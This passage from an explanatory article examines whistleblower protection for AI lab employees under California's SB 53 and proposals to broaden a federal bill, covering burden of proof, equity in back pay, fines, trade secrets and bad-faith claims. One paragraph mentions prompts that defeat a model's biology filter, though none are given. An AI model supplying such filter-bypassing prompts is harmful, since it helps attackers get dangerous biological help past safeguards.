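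Both accounts could also be partly true. A company might receive a genuine complaint about an employee that would normally lead to a warning, but fire her because she had become an obstacle. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. This would be hard to prove if three other managers had received only warnings for similar conduct.

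The OpenAI executive's concerns about child safety were serious, but they probably did not involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Unless she had reported a violation of some law, her claim could have failed because whistleblower law did not cover her concerns, before a court considered why OpenAI fired her.

### Proposals for broader protection

Gitau and colleagues, who work for or with groups that support AI whistleblowers, want Congress to strengthen the federal bill. Their main proposals are these:

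- Cover outside evaluators who have access to a lab's private systems under a written agreement.
- Cover violations of state AI laws, and reports to state officials.
- Presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as a California law already does.
- Forbid employers from retaliating through a worker's visa, and let the worker stay in the country while a complaint is pending.
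- Forbid contract terms that discourage protected reports, even if the employer never enforces them.
- Include lost shares in back pay.
- Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.
- Protect going public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

The proposal on shares addresses the pressure that Kokotajlo faced. The analysis cites self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay were out of work for a year, double back pay on salary alone would be about $557,000, which only replaces the lost pay. Counting the shares would raise it to about $1.1 million. Courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

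The proposed fines are harder to defend at their maximum. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, 1% is $600 million, which is 60,000 times California's $10,000 limit. The current limit is too low to deter, but a $600 million fine for one wrongful dismissal could be far out of proportion to the harm, and companies would still take a much lower maximum seriously.

Companies' objection about trade secrets is weak when the report goes to a government office. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another part of government. Some risk remains because a state office that collects details of labs' security weaknesses becomes a target for hackers. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't require the outside channels to guarantee confidentiality or anonymity, a guarantee that would reassure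 both employees and companies.

The objection is much stronger when the report goes to the public. If an employee posts the prompts that defeat a model's biology filter, no court can undo the disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from their protection for public disclosures, but a company's list of dangerous prompts usually isn't classified. A better rule would protect employees who say publicly that the lab released a model knowing its filter had failed, but wouldn't cover technical details that would help an attacker.

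Broader protection could also attract bad-faith claims. For example, an employee might learn on Monday that his manager plans to fire him for poor work, send a report to the attorney general on Tuesday and lose his job on Friday. A 90-day presumption of retaliation would put the burden on the company, which could answer with performance reviews from before Tuesday. The company would pay some legal fees but shouldn't lose the case. The employee would also need a reasonable belief that the report was true.

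Sincere but vague reports may be a bigger problem. If 200 safety researchers each wrote to the attorney general that superintelligence might kill everyone, a small office could miss the one letter about a skipped test. That is a good reason to keep requiring that a danger be specific, even though this excludes most of the warnings that made news in September 2026.
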